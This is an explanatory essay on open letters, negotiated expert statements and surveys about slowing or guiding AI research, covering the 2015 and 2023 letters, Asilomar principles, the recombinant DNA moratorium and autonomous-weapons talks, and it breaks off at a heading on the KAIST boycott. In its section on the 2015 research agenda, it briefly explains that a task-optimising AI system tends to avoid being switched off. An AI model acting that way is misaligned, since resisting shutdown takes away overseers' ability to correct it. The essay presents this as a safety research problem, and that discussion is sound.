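# Expert surveys and public statements calling for slowing or guiding AI research

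## What open letters, expert statements and expert surveys are

Since 2015, AI researchers, employees of AI companies and public figures have signed open letters about how AI research should proceed. Some signers wanted more work on safety, while others wanted a pause, or a ban on pursuing one particular goal. Over roughly the same period, other researchers have sent questionnaires to people in the field asking for their views, including people who never sign anything. Both letters and surveys offer evidence of what AI experts want done about the pace and direction of AI research.

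On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, urged US lawmakers to let the government temporarily halt development of advanced AI systems. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Other prominent figures think this alarm is misplaced. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Some sceptics also say doomsday talk could lead to rules that favour the largest firms, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Because prominent people hold both views, it helps to know what a list of signatories is evidence of.

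### Frontier AI, superintelligence and automated AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the phrase covers different models from one year to the next.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Few researchers think it exists yet. In an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, 5.9% of respondents said it did, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Definitions vary, even within one campaign. The preamble to the 2025 superintelligence statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, reprinted the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence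 For Now*. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which is a lower bar.

Automated AI research means AI systems developing further AI systems with little human involvement. The worry is that better systems will speed up the research that produces better systems, in a loop. There is some evidence of a partial version of this loop. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot judge how well supported the conclusion is (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should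 they be?*, 2026).

### How people make each kind of document

An open letter is a fixed text, addressed to the public or to named decision-makers, that people choose to sign. Usually a handful of people write it. Future of Life Institute staff drafted the 2023 pause letter and consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), everyone else first saw the letter when asked to sign it. By then they could only accept the wording or decline to sign. The institute acknowledges that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and that people added some false names before publication, as pranks or maliciously.

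Organisers also decide who may sign. Some lists are closed, such as the one for *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), a letter that 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent to its president on 16 September. Others are open to anyone with an email address, such as the petition on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online video creators. Some lists mix specialists with celebrities and try to label them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which is about extinction, lists each signer under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is in the first group. Altman, who runs a rival AI company, is in the second, along with the musician Grimes.

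A negotiated statement is a text whose wording a selected group of experts agreed in discussion before endorsing it. The main examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang first convened in October 2023 (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes a later meeting in Venice, where participants agreed on a consensus statement after three days of talks. Participants in such meetings can get the wording changed, which people who sign an open letter later cannot. But organisers choose whom to invite with a purpose in mind. *International AI safety dialogues*, an IAPS guide for organisers, focuses on dialogues that bring together participants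 from at least US and Chinese institutions to discuss catastrophic risks from misaligned AI systems, and people who think those risks are imaginary are unlikely to be included.

Many expert meetings end without a negotiated statement, and their reports are easy to misread as consensus. After a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a summary with a warning that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. The summary is therefore much stronger evidence of what participants raised than of what they agreed on.

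An expert survey is a questionnaire sent to a defined group of experts, and its organisers count all the answers, whatever views they express. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people feared advanced AI while others dismissed it as science fiction, and they wanted to learn how opinion was distributed. In 2012 and 2013, the two philosophers sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. The research project AI Impacts runs much larger surveys. For its latest, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

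The choice of group strongly affects the results. AI Impacts' researchers think they probably under-counted people at frontier AI companies, the group that signed the 2026 pacing statement, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The "experts" may also not be AI researchers. The 350 respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* work on foreign policy.

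The three kinds overlap a little. The first well-known letter, from January 2015, followed a private conference whose participants had worked out a set of research priorities, as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) recounts. In that respect it resembles a negotiated statement, but the organisers then opened it for signature, and the thousands who signed later had no part in writing it.

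### What each kind of document is evidence of

A letter shows that named people accept one wording. It does not show what share of the field agrees with them, because nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign, agreed with most of it but objected to one clause, or never heard of it. The 2023 pause letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but that count cannot be converted into a rate of agreement.

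Self-selection bias arises when the people counted are those who chose to come forward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large this bias might be. Before a public event at Harvard University, researchers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The means were closer, at 50.5% and 16.2%. People who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried about it than most, but self-selection explains only an unknown part of the gap. The Harvard survey also used slightly different wording, offered answers in bands and sampled a different population, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

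Adding up signatures across letters does not show the industry's opinion either. In July 2026, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 235 companies signed it. The pacing statement, whose signers wanted governments to be able to slow frontier AI, followed four days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI signed the first as a company, while its chief scientist signed the second as an individual. These positions are compatible because the two texts do not contradict each other.

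Signing a letter is some sign of conviction, because it is much riskier than answering an anonymous questionnaire. Signers give their names and usually their employers, and many who signed the pacing statement were asking for a means of slowing their own company's work.

A negotiated statement shows what a small, chosen group could agree on. Because each participant had the chance to object, its wording is better evidence of their views than an open letter's wording is of the views of its thousands of signatories. It probably understates what the boldest participants wanted, since the most cautious also had to accept it. It provides very little evidence about the views of experts who were not invited.

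Survey organisers choose a group of researchers first and count every answer equally, however worried the respondent is. If enough of them answer, the results estimate how opinion is spread across the group. Some self-selection remains because many people don't reply (only about one in ten replied to AI Impacts), but it is probably milder than in open letters, because the invitations went out without regard to anyone's views. Small samples also make the estimates less precise. Cybernews had 103 respondents, of whom nearly four in ten wanted the most advanced AI slowed. Even if they were a random sample of the field, that figure could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The headline figure also depends on which answers a report combines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, grouped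 slowing with stopping and so could report more than half.

Survey answers also apply only to the exact question asked. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods, told TVW that the median view among AI Impacts' respondents was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The 10% figure is correct, but the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents may have had mainly disempowerment in mind.

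Writers who argue for action often cite letters and surveys together as if they were interchangeable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. It cites the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Signatures cannot establish a consensus, and although a survey could in principle, 38% is a large minority. The figure doesn't refute the claim either, because it measures how likely respondents think such an outcome is, and a researcher who answered 5% might well think the threat needs addressing too.

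### Why organisers collect signatures

If surveys are better at measuring opinion, why bother with letters? Mostly because measuring opinion is not what organisers are trying to do.

One aim of these statements is to inform the public and start discussion. The Center for AI Safety introduced the 2023 extinction statement by remarking that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it kept the text to one sentence to overcome this. Another aim is to lend authority to the concern. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes the signers as a "historic coalition" of AI experts, along with philosophers, economists, climate scientists and others. Readers have to judge for themselves how much an economist's name should add on a question about AI. Some organisers also want to put direct pressure on politicians, so Team Human asks signers for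 a postal code in order to forward each signature to the right representative.

The remaining, less obvious aim is to create common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the chief scientists of five rival companies each privately think that the field should slow down, but assume that the other four disagree. None will propose it, because a company that slows alone falls behind. Telling each of them in confidence that the others agree would help only a little, because each would still wonder whether the others had been told. If all five sign a public statement, each knows that the others agree, and knows that they know it too. The preambles to the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement both give "common knowledge" as a purpose, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company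 Thinking Machines, gave it as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An anonymous survey is less effective for this purpose. It can show that many researchers agree, but a scientist at one company can't learn from it who at a rival is among them.

### Five kinds of request

Signers have asked for quite different things, which from mildest to strongest run roughly as follows.

1. Guide research. In the January 2015 letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), signers recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do. Nobody had to stop anything.

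2. Prepare the means to slow it. Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, including being able to slow them. The statement leaves open whether anyone should slow down now, a distinction that the headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) loses, though some signers did call for a slowdown in their personal comments.

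3. Stop one line of research. The standard precedent comes from biology. In the 1970s scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had worked out safety rules. A recent proposal in AI is Amodei's: he wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones.

4. Pause the most advanced work. Signers of the 2023 pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), wanted companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Failing that, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium, meaning a stop to a named activity until a date or a condition is met. Other AI development could carry on.

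5. Prohibit a goal. Signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. News coverage such as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called this a ban. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

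The requests are ordered by how much they would forbid in principle, but a request that forbids more can cause less immediate disruption. A six-month pause would have interrupted work at a few companies in the spring of 2023, whereas a company with no plans to build superintelligence could accept the prohibition without changing anything. Many texts also combine several requests. The 463 signers of the 2026 containment letter wanted developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities off the internet by default, and also proposed an international body to set containment standards and record failures, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

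## Statements asking for AI research to be guided towards safety and ethics

Guiding research is the mildest of the five requests, and people who agree on little else have supported it. LeCun signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter, as did Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later argued that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Signers of these statements mostly want different research, more research or better preparation, all of which companies can provide without pausing training.

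### Research agendas

Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, some from artists and filmmakers, by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted it later that year.

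In its letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that once AI techniques are good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot, so investors pay for more research, which produces further improvements. But researchers had worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and the signers wanted them to work on making AI beneficial as well as capable. Almost immediately, on 15 January, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's proposals, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

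Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research agenda attached to the letter. Its technical part covers four problems:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: making sure the specification was the right one, since a system can meet every formal requirement and still do something nobody wanted.
- Security: stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
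- Control: keeping people able to correct a system that is already running and turns out to be wrong.

The agenda covers each problem in both the short term and the long term. The long-term control problem is the least familiar. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. This applies to almost any task, even if nobody programmed the system to protect itself. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and the agenda recommends more work on how to build one. It also recommends research on economics and law. For example, if self-driving cars halved road deaths, manufacturers might still face thousands of lawsuits over the remaining deaths.

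The Singapore Consensus is the closest thing the 2015 agenda has to a successor. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they published the result in May. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems and intervening in them after release. The last two overlap heavily with the 2015 agenda. Risk assessment is much more prominent than it was in 2015, probably because researchers then had no general-purpose models whose dangerous abilities they could test.

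The Singapore participants also argued that rival companies and countries can still collaborate on some safety research because it gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, as competing aircraft manufacturers do when they exchange safety information. This is plausible for methods of measuring risk, but less so for techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably, because those also make it a better product. Despite the document's name, the participants agreed on what to study and may still disagree about how great the danger is.

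### Principles drafted at conferences

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. To produce a list of principles for AI, the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports on AI and society into a draft, and attendees commented on it before they arrived. At the conference, small groups reworked the wording and added some principles of their own. Everyone then voted on the resulting versions, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported.

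That is a demanding threshold, but it applied to each principle separately. Up to a tenth of attendees could have opposed each of the 23 principles, so in theory every attendee could have opposed two of them. The vote shows that each principle was very popular among the people invited, but not how many of them accepted the whole list.

Attendees of the Asilomar conference agreed that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. This principle, one of the three Asilomar AI Principles that matter most for the pace of research, still allows teams to race if they keep to the standards.

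The "Capability Caution" principle is advice about forecasting, not a cap on what AI may do. Attendees agreed that, since there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Both people who expected superintelligence and those who merely couldn't rule it out could vote for this principle.

The strictest principle covers AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. Attendees wanted strict safety and control measures for such systems but did not specify which ones.

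In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another meeting to write principles, this time in New Orleans. About 90 political, religious, union and community leaders attended without knowing who else would be there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The organisers deliberately left out industry, although technology executives had attended the 2017 conference. FLI's Emilia Javorsky thought corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises reporting by The Verge.

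In March, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It contains 33 principles on five themes: human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, liberty, and company accountability (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Among other things, signers want off-switches for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots before release, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

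*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 908 individual and 313 organisational signatories. They include Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Industry had no part in the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, signed.

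Parts of the declaration go well beyond guidance. The Asilomar attendees wanted strict controls on self-improving systems, whereas the New Orleans coalition wanted nobody to design systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Another clause repeats the demand of the 2025 superintelligence statement almost word for word. The two groups were largely different, and the coalition left out companies, which removed the people most likely to object, so the stronger demands do not show that the people who met in 2017 had hardened their views.

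It is also hard to tell which of the 33 principles any given signer supports. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, used similar words and added its own supplement about workers' rights, in which it refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. Bannon's signature is therefore decent evidence that he wants people to stay in charge of AI, but only weak evidence about his views on narrower issues such as data rights.

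Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the institute's campaigns as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China overtake the United States, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. That objection is strongest against the clauses on superintelligence and self-improvement, while labelling AI-generated content would hardly slow research.

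### Short statements that name no measure

The 2023 extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose any law, institution or research programme.

The Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 statement to one sentence, which made it easier to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Fortune that longer statements can bury the core message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that the signers included many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. One of them, Altman, had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we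 need the pause". The new statement had even less nuance, but it didn't mention a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, also signed.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, also signed the statement but not the earlier pause letter. He avoided criticizing any company while he worked for Google, which he left in May 2023, so his absence from the letter is poor evidence of what he thought of a pause.

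Meyer was unimpressed, and suspected that the sentence's lack of detail attracted company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful and left them free to do as they liked. This may well explain some of the signatures from companies, but not those of professors with no product to promote, or that of the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. He said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these problems in time.

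The statement is too vague to show a legislator which bill to support. A signer could want a ban on superintelligence or only more safety research, and could think extinction likely or merely possible. Still, anyone who signed sincerely must have thought that governments were doing too little about extinction from AI, because in 2023 they had little like the treaties, agencies and large budgets they maintain to deal with nuclear weapons and pandemics.

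Some critics objected to the statement's subject rather than its brevity. The linguist Emily Bender wanted people to worry about the harm that companies were already doing in the name of AI, and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer likewise thought the statement drew attention away from propaganda and bias. Whether it did is an empirical question, since a statement can also raise interest in AI's dangers generally. People can care about both extinction and bias, but politicians' time is limited, so the worry is reasonable.

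In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement organised by economist Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues. Its signers hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people, but they don't name any specific ones.

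More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributed the broad agreement to a "tight and vague" text. Paul Krugman, on the political left, signed alongside Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen, on the right. Bengio and LeCun again appear on the same list. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* points out that Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists who had long played down fears about AI and jobs, also signed. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim, but recent advances have worried him. Signatures from known doubters are more informative than most because they are harder to explain by long-held views.

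The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the request absurd. He wrote that policymakers were being urged to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu replied that companies are already steering AI towards replacing people, so policymakers would be redirecting it.

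Much of this dispute is about how fast AI will change the economy. If the change takes several decades, as it did with steam, Cochrane's advice looks sensible, because governments can wait, see what goes wrong and write better rules. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, thinks societies may have only a few years, in which case "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he said this, and may be unusually exposed to the view that AI is moving fast. The signers claimed only that rapid change is possible, so the statement does not settle how fast it will be.

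Their request for more study is much easier to defend. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign, but a week earlier he had pointed out that five common measures of a job's exposure to AI disagree most about the jobs that people consider most at risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). It is hard to design good policy for telemarketers when economists can't agree on whether AI is doing telemarketers' work.

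### Guidance without alarm

Two letters in 2023 asked for AI research to be guided while playing down or rejecting the idea of catastrophe. In April, shortly after the pause letter, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research, published *Working together on our future with AI*. They acknowledged that AI systems make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help criminals and affect jobs. But they emphasised the benefits, in medicine and education for example, and wanted a "constructive, collaborative, and scientific approach" to the problems. They did not call for a pause, but asked for enough resources for scientists to study large models, access for university researchers to companies' models, and sensible regulation of how people use AI.

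The AAAI leaders' disagreement with those who were more worried is easy to overstate. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a former AAAI president, signed both their April letter and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published in May. He can consistently hold that AI research should continue, that its benefits are large and that the risk of extinction deserves attention. The letters differ mainly in emphasis, which matters when a text is short and many readers see only the headline.

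In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter signed by more than 1,300 people. The signatories called AI a force for good and said it was not an existential threat to humanity. They wanted Britain to lead on professional and technical standards, with properly funded regulators and a code of conduct for people who work on AI.

The BCS signers made their claim conditional on people getting the critical decisions about AI's development and use right. Someone who fears extinction could accept such a claim, since that person usually fears that people will get those decisions wrong. The signers clearly meant something more reassuring, but they didn't argue for it in any detail. Many of them worked in business or general computing rather than AI research, so the letter is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

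### Budgets, regulators and conditional halts

The most specific requests are in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper that Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. SciTechDaily reported their estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The share of publications doesn't directly measure spending, and companies publish only some of their safety work, but a third of budgets would almost certainly have been a very large increase.

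A commitment to spend a set share of a budget on safety is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously, but only if people agree on what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones improves both safety and sales. By relabelling such work, a company could report spending closer to a third of its budget on safety without doing any more research on problems such as how to keep control of systems more capable than their developers.

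The co-authors' main request to governments was for expert oversight bodies that can act quickly, with much more funding. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year at the time, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. They also wanted governments to make rigorous risk assessments compulsory. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that their system will not cause harm, as companies do in aviation. A regulator could then act without first showing that a system is dangerous, because the developer would have to show that it is safe.

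The co-authors disagreed with the AAAI and BCS signers about how much alarm was warranted, but they too had to allow for uncertainty about how fast AI would advance. They proposed requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects little progress can accept such a rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to apply rarely. Russell, one of the co-authors, dismissed the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, remarking that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Measuring capabilities is a harder problem, because a trigger fails if tests miss a dangerous capability or if a developer has a reason not to look for it.

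"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in May 2024, called for governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections are ready. The proposal did not require any company to stop work immediately. How much it would slow research later depends on which capabilities would trigger a halt and who decides whether the protections are adequate.

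## Calls to stop or delay one line of research

When scientists ask colleagues to stop one kind of experiment, anyone can check later whether the experiments stopped. Scientists and other experts have made such requests about genetic engineering, autonomous weapons, software that claims to predict crime, and conscious machines. The number of signers explains very little about the results. The most successful request had 11 signers, and one with about 20,000 has still not led to a treaty.

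### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes might get into living *E. coli*, which are common in the human gut, and endanger laboratory workers. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists at the conference where he spoke voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

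The committee's 11 members published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that such strains did not already carry;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

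The signers asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. They asked only for care in experiments with DNA from animal cells. They conceded that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated. The request to wait also applied to Berg, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the techniques.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as air locks and filtered exhaust air, or biological, such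 as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Participants still wanted to defer some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the second biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the lab. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years.

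The agreement at Asilomar was less smooth than people tend to remember. Grace (2015) studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to see what it might teach people worried about AI. According to the study, *The Asilomar Conference*, the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against.

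The moratorium held partly because the signers described the experiments precisely enough for any biologist to tell whether a plan fell under the letter. The field was also small, which probably made it easier to reach agreement and notice violations. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could refuse money to anyone who ignored its guidelines, but that explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the moratorium, which nobody enforced. In 1974 and 1975 scientists had to rely on social pressure, and many of them feared that if they didn't write the rules, politicians would. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies similar factors across six historical cases, though six is too few to show how much each one matters.

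Berg (2004) doubted in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the same approach would work for later controversies, because economic self-interest and irreconcilable ethical views now get in the way. Both problems apply to AI. The most capable models come from competing companies that don't depend on research grants, so no funder has the leverage that the NIH had.

The feared dangers seem to have barely existed. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had run hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Opponents of slowing AI can reasonably cite this as a case of eminent experts worrying about nothing. But the signers didn't claim that a disaster was likely, and a small chance of an epidemic can justify a seven-month delay. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Peterson's (2010) teaching case on the conference, complained that the NIH dismantled the controls "without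 anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards." The later safety record doesn't refute her, since her criticism was about what scientists knew at the time.

Because the danger turned out to be so small, nobody learned whether the scientists could have sustained a longer pause. Grace also points out that precautions that only reduce the number of accidents may not help much against the worst ones. If organisms escaped once a month and better procedures halved the rate, the escape of one that could destroy civilisation would be delayed by only about a month. The case is a good precedent for a short pause on a few well-defined experiments, but a poor one for stopping a large and profitable field for years.

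### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons in a letter organised by the Future of Life Institute (2015). The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This included armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description, but not drones whose human operators choose every target. The signers thought such weapons were feasible within years, and feared an arms race. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

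By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", according to Stop Killer Robots. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as "offensive" and as "meaningful human control". Software that helps to shoot down incoming missiles might also help to guide an attack, and it is unclear whether a person who approves a machine's targets every few seconds has meaningful control.

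Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to help move along UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and lasers. In 2017 Walsh organised another letter, in which the founders of AI and robotics companies asked the countries in the talks to find a way to protect people from autonomous weapons. In 2018 researchers and companies, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike the two letters, the pledge restricted what its signers could do, but arms manufacturers could decline to sign it.

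Diplomats have moved slowly. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure. At a review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed binding limits, and the subject went back to a group of experts. The parties agreed only to recognise principles from 2019, under which international law applies to these weapons and humans remain responsible for their use (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*).

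The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prohibit or restrict such weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members instead gave government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

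Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Both descriptions are fair, because a mandate to write a text goes further than the 2021 outcome, but there is still no ban more than 11 years after the researchers' letter. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

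Even if every AI researcher in the world had signed, a treaty might not have come any sooner. The countries that can block it also expect to benefit most from the weapons, and they can employ people who didn't sign. Campaigners have suggested that willing states make their own treaty and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that largely worked for anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would not bind the leading developers unless they joined.

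### The boycott of KAIST

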